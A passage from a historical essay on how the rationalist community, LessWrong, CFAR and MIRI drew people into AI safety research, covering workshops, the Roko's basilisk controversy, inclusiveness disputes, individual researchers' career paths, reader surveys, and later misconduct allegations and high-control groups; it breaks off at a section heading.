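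An organiser replied that a bed and meals cost about $115 a night. A three-day camp took four nights, which used up $460 of the $650 fee. The remaining $190 from each of two dozen participants would total about $4,600. Five staff members, most of them on $3,000 a month, needed over a month to prepare each camp. That preparation cost at least $15,000, so the camps were clearly not a way of making money. The organiser also described an exercise on working out how much a piece of information is worth before paying for it. The programme was not ready. When a reader asked for negative reviews, an organiser published the complaints from the previous year's anonymous survey.

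These were good answers to the suspicion of fraud, but the word "cult" was harder to get rid of. According to RationalWiki, search engines began to suggest it to people who looked up LessWrong. Some members then wrote "phyg" instead, which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet, but this was unlikely to reassure newcomers who asked what it meant.

*Why I Am Not a Rationalist* describes friends warning that the community was a cult. One reader commented that HPMOR was outstanding and LessWrong fun to read, "but that's as far as I want to get involved". The reader would have made an exception for anyone who could help program assembly-line robots.

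The promise of a new way to think also attracted some people for bad reasons. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with the community's more extreme later groups, wrote in Asterisk that the Sequences often drew people who wanted an authority to perfect their thinking and give them a role in saving humanity. Brennan found that groups stayed healthier when members learned to program or wrote papers than when they spent their time analysing one another's minds.

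### Telling a good workshop from an intense one

A sceptical reader asked what evidence there was for the camps that a Christian retreat could not produce as easily. Yudkowsky replied that a participant had volunteered to carry out the one-year follow-up, and that people almost never volunteer for things and then do them. Somebody pointed out that people who come home from a retreat "on fire for God" also volunteer for things and do them.

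Nobody disputed that people had loved the camp and felt transformed, but another reader distinguished this from the claim that it had made them measurably better at reasoning or at running their lives. Nearly all self-help camps get glowing reviews, so the reviews are very weak evidence of such improvement. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 workshops do lasting good, and that 95% of the good ones and 85% of the useless ones get glowing reviews. Then 95 good workshops and 765 useless ones get such reviews, so a workshop with glowing reviews has an 11% chance of being good, only slightly above the 10% chance for any workshop.

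Even sincere gratitude years later may be weak evidence that a course was good. One reader imagined a person who learns at a Jehovah's Witness retreat to refuse blood transfusions. After an accident, this person would be glad to have learned it, even if refusing blood was fatal. People judge a course by the beliefs it has given them, so they will usually rate a persuasive one well whether or not its lessons are true.

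The before-and-after tests that one reader had asked for would be better evidence. They could measure a skill the camp was meant to teach, such as making forecasts that come true as often as the forecaster expects. If 60% of good workshops and only 5% of useless ones passed, passing would raise the chance that a workshop was good from 10% to 57%.

The rejected applicants in Salamon's control group had stayed at home, so even a clear difference between them and the attendees might have been due to a week in good company. One reader suspected that Christian retreats also do lasting good, because people rise to the expectations of those around them. Sending the control group to an equally friendly retreat with different lessons would have controlled for this.

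Almost a year later, a participant who worked at the games company Valve said he dressed better, felt more relaxed among strangers, and had deliberately made himself want children after his wife said she wanted them. His account is better evidence than a rating given on the last day, but religious converts also change their lives. Another participant admitted that someone back from a Christian retreat would give the same report in different words.

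### What experts could check

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, was the kind of person the Institute needed. For years he had found few people to talk to about decision theory, and he later improved on Yudkowsky's proposal, timeless decision theory.

That theory deals with cases like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the standard theory recommends it. But someone playing against an exact copy of themselves knows that both will make the same choice. Both will get either $10 or $1, so a player who follows Yudkowsky's theory cooperates.

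Yudkowsky had published only an outline of his theory, and thought that any competent philosopher who had read the right books could reconstruct the rest. He considered finishing his book on rationality more important than writing up the mathematics with "impressive Greek symbols". Dai replied that the outline had given him an intuitive understanding and some research ideas, but not enough detail to look for mistakes. He proposed that scientific publications should describe an idea in enough detail for readers to find any flaw in it. People who get stuck while reconstructing a theory cannot tell whether the theory is wrong or they have misunderstood it, and most will give up.

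This was a serious problem for the Institute, which believed it had to get its answer right without trial and error and so badly needed people who could find its mistakes. Dai knew that informal work could succeed, because one of his own cryptographic designs had over eighty citations even though he had posted it only on a mailing list and his homepage. But the Institute depended on donors, and he noted that the non-experts among them had little besides its academic status to judge it by.

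In a comment on *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, one defender answered doubts about the Institute by asking, "who else is there?" and arguing that everyone else in AI treated the danger from AI as a distraction. That might persuade a donor who already cared about AI risk, but a mathematician choosing a career could work on something else.

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published a longer criticism on LessWrong. By RationalWiki's account, he argued that the Institute avoided testing its claims and had little basis for believing in its own superior rationality. Readers' votes made his post the most popular in the site's history, so a newcomer could see that they welcomed criticism from a hostile expert. Karnofsky later softened his view.

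### Roko's post

Yudkowsky had handled an unwelcome argument very differently in July 2010. A prominent contributor who signed as Roko imagined a future AI that did what humanity would ideally want. He reasoned that it would have wanted people to create it sooner, so it might punish those who had known about existential risk but had not given all their spare money to prevent it. People who had thought about this possibility would be in the most danger. Roko meant this as a reason never to build such an AI. Most readers rejected the argument because, once the AI existed, punishing people could not change the past and would waste resources.

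According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky responded by calling Roko an idiot, deleting the post and its comments, and banning the subject for several years. He did not believe Roko's version, but he worried that some variation might work and thought it wrong to spread an idea that could hurt whoever read it. Roko had mentioned that somebody at the Institute was having nightmares about it.

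The ban made some people want to know more. *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* was a member's protest against deletions. In the comments, a reader who had only seen references to the forbidden idea was now "extremely curious", while another was pleased not to know it. The protester had promised that whenever Yudkowsky deleted something, they would send emails in support of a harmful law to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001%. A commenter calculated that each such increase would kill 6,790 people on average, one millionth of everyone alive. The exchange probably gave visitors a very poor impression of how the community reasoned about AI risk.

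A few months after the deletion, someone described the affair on RationalWiki and inferred that LessWrong's members believed Roko. The members could not discuss it on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source for years. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the idea, and *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* says that writers elsewhere mistook it for a way to frighten people into donating. A reader of *Todays xkcd* thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people relied on RationalWiki when he had censored discussion on LessWrong. Yudkowsky later admitted that he had reacted "very foolishly", and LessWrong eventually lifted the ban.

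### Inclusiveness and free speech

In January 2014 the feminist blogger Apophemi explained why they kept away from the rationalist community even though they thought it "super cool and interesting". Members would calmly discuss almost any idea, including ideas Apophemi found threatening. Apophemi argued that unlimited discussion is most comfortable for people with the most social privilege. Apophemi also said they could not consider someone's arguments in good faith while that person was challenging certain basic beliefs.

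Scott Alexander replied that a place cannot always be safe for two groups at once. He wrote that rationalists also needed somewhere to reason about things when other people found it socially unacceptable. He doubted that offensive talk explained who came, and noted that the share of transgender people was about five times as high on LessWrong as in the general population.

Kuhn thought Alexander was right to protect free discussion but too quick to dismiss the complaint. In his view, a community may have to choose between inclusiveness and free speech, but only after it has made all the improvements that harm neither, and he did not think LessWrong had reached that point. He also noted, as Alexander had not, that LessWrong had smaller shares of black and Hispanic members than the general population.

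Alexander answered that Kuhn had not named any of these free improvements. If members stopped discussing whatever put people off, he expected the demands to continue until utilitarianism and atheism were unwelcome too. He also gave the example of medicine, which attracted plenty of women although senior doctors were notorious for bullying junior ones. But people put up with a lot in medicine because it offers a good salary and a respected career, while a visitor to a blog loses very little by leaving. And the earlier dispute about women had produced one nearly free improvement, to stop describing them as prizes.

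The discussion on LessWrong, *[LINK] Why I’m not on the Rationalist Masterlist*, was not very welcoming. One commenter wrote that they had recommended the site to friends without male privilege, and nearly all of them had turned away. The commenter wanted it to be "unsafe" to say misogynist things there. Somebody swore at this commenter and called the proposal fascism. Someone replied more calmly that most people's friends, male or female, were not interested in LessWrong. A woman on the site agreed that it handled such subjects badly, but did not recognise the commenter's description of it. Another reader said they wept to imagine what Apophemi would think of the discussion.

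The novelist Andrew Hickey, whom RationalWiki quotes, had been on LessWrong "in a very low-key way" for quite a while. He came for the interesting conversation and overlooked the odd beliefs. Then he noticed a racist who kept talking about IQ, and later the pickup artists, and he ended up wanting to burn the place down. His reasons for leaving are known only because he wrote about them. People who gave up on the Sequences after three essays, or who never followed up on an unanswered application, left hardly any record, so nobody can tell which of these deterrents did the Institute the most harm.

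## How early recruits became AI safety researchers, 2010 to 2026

Few of the people who stayed became researchers, but those who did often described how it happened. The Institute's early researchers included the former visiting fellows Peter de Blanc and Kaj Sotala, the volunteer Carl Shulman and the associate Daniel Dewey. The Institute began to hire more researchers after it became MIRI in 2013 and turned from outreach to technical research. In a public question session, MIRI (2016) named six researchers who joined in 2014 and 2015. All six had spent time with MIRI, CFAR or the rationalist community before joining.

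### From the Sequences to MIRI

Nate Soares was looking for a cause long before anyone recruited him to one. He decided to save the world when he was fourteen. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares (2014) wrote that he then "fumbled around" for nine years and missed both existential risk and the idea of an intelligence explosion. *On saving the world* starts the story of his motives earlier, with a question he asked his priest on his eighth birthday.

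He read the Sequences around the beginning of 2013 and took months to come to terms with them. That summer he started studying mathematics and donating to MIRI, and in December he attended one of its research workshops. MIRI then hired him and another workshop participant, Benja Fallenstein.

Soares got in so quickly because of Fallenstein. CFAR (2017), in a collection of stories about its former participants, reports that MIRI took him on because she had asked after him. She had worked with MIRI while studying at the University of Vienna, and they had already discussed a full-time job. She found the idea of taking it unbearable and could not easily explain why. After a CFAR workshop in July 2013, a staff member helped her work out what felt so bad about leaving her doctorate. She realised she could fix these problems and took the job.

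Fallenstein and Soares both already accepted the argument about AI by then. Fallenstein needed help with a decision about her own life, and Soares needed someone inside MIRI to notice him. Soares became executive director in May 2015, just over two years after reading the Sequences. His publisher, Hachette, now lists him as MIRI's president.

### Students who stopped waiting

Jessica Taylor belonged to the Bay Area rationalist community and planned to work on machine learning at Google, where she hoped to have some effect on safety. She spent much of a CFAR workshop in January 2015 thinking about her career and discussing it with staff and other participants. That August she joined MIRI instead of Google. She later led MIRI's machine learning research, which Soares thought would probably not have existed without her.

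Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student in mathematics at UCLA, had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems. With a year of his doctorate left, he was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral job in combinatorics. In July 2015 he went to the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, where people got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an odd time of year. He finished the doctorate in five months and started at MIRI that December. He came up with logical induction while walking to the office one day. It is a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares considered it MIRI's most important result in five years.

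Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a logic student at Berkeley, had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. At the same summer programme, he realised he did not have to wait for permission. He became a research associate and wrote the paper on logical induction with Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor and others.

Patrick LaVictoire took longer to join MIRI. A CFAR workshop in 2012 helped him decide to leave academia for a job in Silicon Valley. The move did not itself contribute to AI safety, but it brought him closer to people around MIRI. He went to MIRI's research workshops, helped write a paper and joined the staff in 2015. The sixth of the new researchers was evidently Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's early leaders.

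MIRI had considered looking for a senior mathematician to supervise its other researchers. But it most needed people who could turn vague problems into mathematics, and Soares had not found that this ability came with seniority, so MIRI hired people early in their careers.

The stories CFAR chose to publish are all successes. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a man called Arthur describes attending one of the later workshops for computer scientists. Half a week afterwards, a recruiter told him that MIRI did not want to go any further with him for now. Someone involved in the decision replied that Arthur was smart but had too little background in AI safety, and that the workshop had been a gamble that "hadn't paid off". Most of the students who succeeded already had that background when they came to their workshops.

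### A group house in Boston

Victoria Krakovna had read rationalist writing online but had not thought much about AI safety when she went to one of the Institute's camps in the summer of 2011. That autumn she moved to Boston for a doctorate and got in touch with local people she had met at the camp. Her conversations with the Boston group made her take the danger more seriously. She helped found Citadel, the group house, and in the autumn of 2013 Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark came to visit.

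The following March, the three of them and two others founded the Future of Life Institute. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, who did much of the work for its first conference on AI safety, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. She met DeepMind's leaders there, and by January 2017 she was a researcher on its safety team. The job required a doctorate, and she thinks she finished hers at least a year sooner because she was willing to change her project and her adviser in her fourth year. She partly credits CFAR for that willingness.

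More than three years passed between the camp and the conference, and the camp's organisers could not have planned most of what happened in that time. But the camp did give her acquaintances in the city where she was about to live, which reading at home had not.

Meeting people who already worked on the problem also changed how others saw their options. Stephanie Zolayvar, a software engineer at Google, was donating to charity, and began to see herself as someone who could do such work only after she got to know people who did. Eric Rogstad thinks that without CFAR he would have kept an ordinary programming job and donated a tenth of his income. Both were recruited to the cause but did not become researchers. They moved to Arbital, a small company that was building a website for discussing complicated subjects.

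### Researchers who came from elsewhere

When someone asked in 2016 who else was worth following, MIRI named a dozen people outside its staff. At least three had older ties to the community. Eric Drexler had belonged to the extropians list, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute was a MIRI research associate, and Paul Christiano had long worked with MIRI. The list also included Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who later wrote *Human Compatible*, and machine learning researchers at Google, OpenAI and Stanford.

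Christiano trained in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) introduced him as a member of OpenAI's safety team and reported that he was more hopeful than MIRI. He saw no good evidence for confident pessimism, and thought that people who weren't yet worried might become so as AI approached human level. By the time of his public question session, *AMA* (2021), he had his own research centre and hoped to hire about two researchers that year.

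Chris Olah, also on MIRI's list, had spoken at the Institute's Singularity Summit four years earlier. He appears in the transcript, *Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows* (2012), with three other young people who had each accepted $100,000 to leave college and pursue their own projects. He was working on software for 3D printing, but his short talk was about mathematics. He suggested describing exponential growth by how much a quantity multiplies at each moment instead of how much it adds. He did not mention any danger from AI. By 2016 he was at Google Brain and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented safety as a set of practical problems in machine learning. The Summit may have introduced him to people who cared about AI risk, but his appearance there is not evidence that it recruited him.

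Soares said that a number of AI researchers, including quite prominent ones, had told him they had largely agreed with the concerns for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. He thought that *Concrete Problems* might mark the turning point, and that the Puerto Rico conference had also helped. If he was right, respectable papers and events brought in people who were already convinced, whether by blogs and workshops or by their own reasoning.

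### What 217 people remembered

These stories cannot show how common each route was. Open Philanthropy tried to find out in autumn 2020 by surveying 217 people whose careers it expected to do an unusual amount of good. Most worked on or were interested in improving the far future, including by reducing the risk from AI, but not all were AI safety researchers. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, thinks most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, so it largely missed the generation of Soares and Krakovna.

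Open Philanthropy expected the form to take two hours, but Rose guesses that most people needed closer to three. Leaders of MIRI and CFAR, two of the organisations in question, advised on the design.

Rose read each person's account of how they first met effective altruism, rationality or related ideas. In Open Philanthropy's results, the median respondent did so at age 20, in about 2015. LessWrong and HPMOR had each introduced a somewhat larger share of these people than of effective altruists in general. When a friend mentioned HPMOR in passing and the respondent then read it all and moved on to LessWrong, Rose credited the story, reasoning that any friend could have mentioned it. Under this rule, about 26% of respondents came through a personal contact, compared with 36% if every case that involved another person counts. No individual had introduced more than two respondents.

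The sources that first introduced respondents to the subject were not always the ones that helped them most. A school or university class introduced about nine respondents (4%), more than Nick Bostrom's writings did. But when respondents rated how much 34 organisations, writings and groups had helped them, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings were among the highest rated. People apparently often read Bostrom after something else had made them curious. CFAR and LessWrong did at least as well as these writings on some measures and much worse on others. The survey counted Yudkowsky's essays separately from LessWrong, which lowered the site's score.

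The results depended heavily on how Open Philanthropy asked. One measure gave an influence such as CFAR 1 point for each person it had helped slightly, 3 for each it had helped and 10 for each it had helped a lot, and deducted the same points for harm. For another measure, respondents named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. Fewer than 16 people named CFAR, but it still came fourth because answers varied so much. In a sample of 50 forms, about a fifth of respondents contradicted themselves by naming something and then leaving it out when they chose their top influences from the list.

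Respondents also reported bad feelings and effects more often for rationalist organisations and writings than for others. The responses do not include people whom these organisations and writings had driven away entirely.

### Newer ways in

LessWrong was one of the most common ways into effective altruism in the movement's first years, but it later became less common. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked a much broader group how they first heard of effective altruism. Of those who got involved that year, 17.1% named a personal contact, 16.5% named 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and 15.2% named a podcast. Among people who specified the podcast, 59% named Sam Harris's. If they were typical of everyone who named a podcast, about 9% of the year's newcomers first heard of effective altruism through his.

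Video had become important too. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, surveyed people interested in the field. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked on the survey estimated from the timing of the answers that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The same person recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents asked for help that already existed, whereas viewers of Yudkowsky's early dialogues had had nowhere obvious to go next.

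More jobs were also available than in 2009, when the Institute offered volunteers a bed and meals and hardly anyone else was hiring. The same analysis includes 61 people who took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two said they would seek funding for themselves.

By 2024 most people in the field were too young to have been recruited directly through the early channels. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* draws on responses from about 125 alignment researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at nonprofits, and in training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Most were under 30, so they had been 19 or younger at the end of 2013. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. Some may well have read HPMOR at school, but AE Studio's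 published results focus on their personalities and opinions rather than on how they entered the field.

Even these figures probably overstate the old community's place in the field. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it would have missed university researchers who read neither. Men outnumbered women among the respondents by almost nine to one, about the same ratio as among LessWrong's readers in 2012. In AE Studio's parallel survey of effective altruists, the ratio was two to one.

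### How many would have come anyway

CFAR asked the people in its stories to guess what would have happened without the step that brought them in.

| Researcher | Step | Guess about what would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Fallenstein asked after him | Involved at least two years later |
| Taylor | Workshop, January 2015 | Joined MIRI later, with a 10–50% chance of never joining |
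| Garrabrant | Summer programme, July 2015 | Most likely joined half a year later, but perhaps took a postdoctoral job |
| LaVictoire | Workshop, 2012 | A 30% chance of working at MIRI instead of 60% |
| Krakovna | Camp, 2011, and the Boston group | Less likely to work on AI safety |

Most of them thought the step had sped up their entry into the field more than it had caused it. Suppose that each person's work counts for five years. If Garrabrant would certainly have joined half a year later anyway, the programme gained half a year of his work. For Taylor, suppose a 30% chance that she would never have joined, and otherwise a delay of one year. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 years. Counting both as full recruits would credit CFAR with ten years of research instead of 2.7.

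LaVictoire guessed that the workshop raised his chance of joining from 30% to 60%. If that is right and the workshop could not have put him off, similar reasoning gives a 50% chance that he would have joined anyway. He warned that he did not expect to be good at such estimates. All these people were also judging an organisation with close ties to their employer or their friends, which may have made them generous.

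Credit is also hard to divide. Soares's recruitment depended on the Sequences interesting him, MIRI meeting him at a workshop and Fallenstein speaking up. Fallenstein might not have been there without CFAR. Crediting each of these four influences with a recruit would count one researcher four times. Ben Hoffman, a writer who attended a camp in 2011 and later studied the risks of AI, estimated that CFAR deserved about 20% of the credit for the changes in his thinking and the rest of the rationalist community 40%.

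An early arrival may still have been worth a great deal. Soares believed that if one of MIRI's researchers had not joined between 2013 and 2016, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team, because it could not find enough suitable people. In January 2017 it had only six research fellows. A two-year delay in one of them joining would have been a serious loss to such a small group, particularly if that person was Soares, who was soon running it. By 2024 someone with the same interests could have found AI safety through a course, a podcast or a job advertisement, and an organisation that lost one applicant had a better chance of finding another.

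Christiano saw a possible downside to arriving early. When a reader asked him to imagine that his research had done harm, his first explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done it better. Newcomers might feel they had to deal with his ideas to be taken seriously, or might assume he had the problem under control.

### Recruits who helped to build advanced AI

Some of the people MIRI recommended in 2016 went on to make AI much more capable. Dario Amodei, another author of *Concrete Problems*, was then at OpenAI. He and Olah later helped found Anthropic, which Amodei runs. The company now makes some of the world's strongest models.

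Christiano's best-known work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In 2021 he said he was especially proud of making it more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The method is a way to make AI do what people want, but companies also used it to turn language models into chat assistants that millions of people would pay for.

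He defended this kind of work by arguing that even if he tried full time to speed up AI, he would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of the work on safety. If 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capability, for example, one more person adds 1% to safety research and only 0.01% to capability research. A commenter objected that people who are right about AI safety probably also understand something about AI's future that the rest of the field has missed, so each of them might speed up AI far more than an ordinary researcher would. If one of them were worth twenty ordinary researchers, that person would add 0.2% to capability research, which is still less than 1% but no longer negligible if the safety work achieves little.

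*Expected impact of a career in AI safety* quotes Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy on the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and accelerate AI progress. Berger took no firm position on whether Nielsen was right or whether this would clearly be bad.

MIRI's staff had mixed feelings about OpenAI as early as 2016. They were on good terms with many people there and pleased that it took long-term safety seriously. But they thought another leading laboratory made an arms race more likely, and more money for AI research left less time to prepare. Open Philanthropy was still optimistic in 2020. When it weighted its survey by how much good it expected each person's career to do, OpenAI's employees tended to receive high weights. Some of them left shortly afterwards to form Anthropic.

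## What the early recruitment left in the field, 2014 to 2026

Today's AI safety researchers share many habits with the early readers of LessWrong, but some of these habits may come from computer science or from the Bay Area in general. A link to the early recruitment is more plausible when the same people or organisations carried a habit forward than when many unrelated groups share it.

### Forums, probabilities and borrowed words

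The field's practice of publishing on forums clearly comes from the early community. Muehlhauser preferred blog posts to journals in 2011, and researchers still post results and criticism on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work run by LessWrong's team. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four channels through which the field's ideas spread: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. By 2011 the Singularity Institute had used or planned a version of each, including the forecasting website its visiting fellows worked on and the prizes it could not yet afford.

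Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The early community is only partly responsible for this distance from universities. The article also points out that a university could have afforded to train an early language model, yet OpenAI made the breakthrough in 2018. Research on making AI more capable was moving to companies too, without any encouragement from LessWrong.

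Stating probabilities is weaker evidence of a link, because forecasters, gamblers and statisticians do it too. Long practice also hasn't made LessWrong's readers very good at it. In the site's 2023 survey, people guessed the weight of NASA's Opportunity rover (185 kilograms) and gave the chance that their guess was correct to within 10%. The average chance they gave was 22%, but only about 12% of the guesses were that close.

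Vocabulary is better evidence, since outsiders would be unlikely to invent the same odd phrases. In the 2023 survey, the two lessons tied for most used were "making beliefs pay rent" (a belief should shape what you expect) and noticing when you are confused, both from Yudkowsky's essays. Rationalists also use "lightcone", a term from physics, to mean the entire future of the observable universe. Mike Blume told Asterisk that in the visiting fellows' house he dragged himself out of bed because the lightcone depended on it. The organisation that runs LessWrong is now called Lightcone Infrastructure.

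### Berkeley

Lightcone Infrastructure owes both its name and its Berkeley campus directly to the old community. In *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, it announced that it had finished renovating seven buildings and would rent them out for events. It estimated a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with better terms for projects it thought good for the world.

*Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, from December 2025, describes a typical enthusiast, a composite of real people, who has reread HPMOR several times and falls in love with the place. The writer thinks the conferences' appeal comes more from the people than from the buildings. If so, someone who moves to Berkeley after enjoying a conference may be disappointed, because most of the other guests will have gone home.

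In the 2023 survey, 82.5% of the readers who answered had never visited the Californian community in person, and about 6% had spent years in it. The area's technology companies would have drawn AI researchers there even without the rationalists. Residential training programmes for newcomers resemble the visiting fellowships, but universities have run summer schools for much longer, so the resemblance alone does not show that the programmes grew out of the fellowships.

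### LessWrong's readers ten years on

Volunteers continued the reader surveys after Scott Alexander stopped running them, and LessWrong's *Surveys* lists the results. The number of respondents peaked at 3,083 in 2016 and has been far lower since.

| | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,503 | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Mean age | 27.7 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Women | 12% | 13% | 15% | 12% |
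| United States | 55% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Students | 37% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| Work or study in AI | 3% | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Atheist | 80% | 76% | 78% | 78% |
| Came through HPMOR | 26% | 29% | 28% | 22% |
| Came through Scott Alexander's blog | 3% | 9% | 16% | 17% |

The later percentages leave out people who skipped a question, which makes them slightly higher than they would have been by the 2014 method.

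The average respondent was about four years older in 2024 than in 2014. If the same people had answered both times, the difference would have been ten years, so younger readers were still arriving. But just over half of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier survey, compared with a quarter in 2022, so the survey may increasingly reach the site's veterans and miss casual readers.

HPMOR was still bringing people in almost ten years after its last chapter. Of the 42 people in the 2024 survey who had found the community within the past year, eight came through the story and nine through Alexander's blog.

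The share of respondents who work on or study AI changed the most, and was about five times as high in 2024 as in 2014. Some of these people may have taken up AI because of LessWrong, while others came to LessWrong because they already worked on AI. The surveys do not separate the two groups.

AE Studio's survey of the researchers themselves has a similar problem, since it found nearly all of them through LessWrong. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that men made up 84% of the sample. At nine men to every woman, that is about 105 men and 12 women. Alexander once estimated that computer science was about 80% male. At that ratio, a sample of 117 men and women would include about 23 women.

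Alignment research looks more male than computer science, but the gap may not be a legacy of the early recruitment. Machine learning could be more male than the rest of computer science. If women were only 12% of machine learning researchers, for example, we would expect 14 women in the sample, which would account for almost all of the gap. A survey that recruits through a mostly male website will also get mostly male respondents, whatever the makeup of the field.

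Berg and colleagues found that researchers misjudge one another's values, which may be a subtler legacy of the early recruitment. Respondents overestimated by about two and a half times how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and they underestimated how much colleagues valued hard work, collaboration and people skills. The Institute had spent years asking for geniuses and olympiad winners. It may still have a reputation for those standards after dropping them, and this could discourage capable people who think they are not clever enough.

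### Work, housing and relationships

Sonia Joseph was 14 when she first read HPMOR, and she read it four times in her teens. She felt out of place at her suburban high school in Massachusetts, Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek (2023). She looked up Yudkowsky's other writing, became interested in rationalism and effective altruism, and eventually moved to the Bay Area. The early recruiters would have counted this as a complete success for the story.

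Joseph found the Bay Area scene much more tight-knit than she had expected from the internet. According to passages of Huet's article quoted in Wikipedia's *Rationalist community*, many people worked together, invested in one another's companies, lived in shared houses and socialised mainly with each other. Eight women alleged pervasive sexual misconduct in these circles, including abuse and harassment, and said that others had often played it down.

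Eight accounts cannot show whether misconduct was more common there than elsewhere, because nobody knows how many women belonged to these circles or how many kept quiet. But the arrangement Huet described makes any misconduct harder to report. A woman who complains about a colleague may also be complaining about her landlord's friend or her own investor, so she risks her job, her home and her social life.

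One community member interviewed for Ozy Brennan's Asterisk article suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse with an unusual philosophical excuse gets more attention than ordinary abuse. This could explain why journalists write so much about a small community, but it does not answer the complaint that members played down what the women told them.

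Brennan, also a rationalist, largely accepted the criticism of how people lived. In the article, Brennan advises readers to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who are not rationalists. Organisations had already had trouble handling complaints, as the failure of CFAR's volunteer council in 2018 showed.

### High-control groups near the community

Brennan's article was mainly about a rarer and more extreme problem, the perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that had formed in or near the community. Some of them did serious harm. At Leverage Research, whose staff lived and worked together in Oakland, researchers developed a theory of the mind and tried it on one another in sessions that were sometimes hours long. They used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that seemed to pass from person to person. Many gradually came to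 believe that the occult was real, and eventually people had to work around one another's beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to buy groceries.

The best-known group is the Zizians, a loose circle of vegan anarchists who hoped to transcend human limits through technology. Brennan links the group to six violent deaths, Wikipedia says it is suspected of involvement in four murders, and the journalist Max Read puts the number of murders at six or more. The counts probably differ partly because not every death was a murder of an outsider. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter *The Ruffian*, notes that a gun battle in Vermont killed both a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian. He adds that most rationalists are appalled by the group.

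Many scholars of such groups think that the beliefs matter less than isolation, lack of sleep and a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed. The Zizians had argued for years in favor of a version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. Nobody gains by threatening a person who is known never to give in, but the strategy only works if the other side knows this and backs down, and a police officer is likely to do neither. Brennan's evidence that the belief itself was dangerous includes a man who is accused of murdering a witness against several Zizians and who seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative, since they have no former members to interview.

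The early community encouraged two habits that may have made such groups more likely. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on whatever follows from their beliefs, and people who pursue their goals even when this means breaking the usual rules. Both habits are risky if the belief behind them is wrong. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts sometimes "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

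The importance of the cause added to the pressure. People who believe that AI may soon kill everyone will want to help, but many lack the skills for research or policy work. According to Brennan, the lucky ones are repeatedly rejected or move from one small grant to another, while the unlucky ones join a dysfunctional group that promises to fix whatever is holding them back. In 2009 Salamon had urged people who doubted themselves to apply anyway, since it took only an email. By 2025 Brennan was asking the community to be honest about whether people would ever get a job in AI safety, and to stop treating those who couldn't as if their lives were pointless.

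Blume's history suggests that things did not have to end badly for a vulnerable recruit. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he came to the fellows' house, and he believed in the cause as strongly as anyone. The others helped him learn practical skills, and he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. One interviewee thought the early members had supported struggling newcomers better, then "pulled the ladder up behind them" once they succeeded. Brennan was not sure, because the early community had failed some people too.

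Brennan did not compare rationalists with similar idealistic young people elsewhere, so the interviews cannot show how much of the trouble came from the Sequences. Long, intense conversations about everybody's psychology are also a Bay Area tradition outside the rationalist community.

In *2022 Survey Results*, 10% of the LessWrong readers who answered thought the site was a cult, 27% said maybe and 63% said no. Some were surely joking, since the question came just after one about whether a stranger in a hooded robe had ever offered them the secrets of the universe.

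### The argument about transhumanist roots

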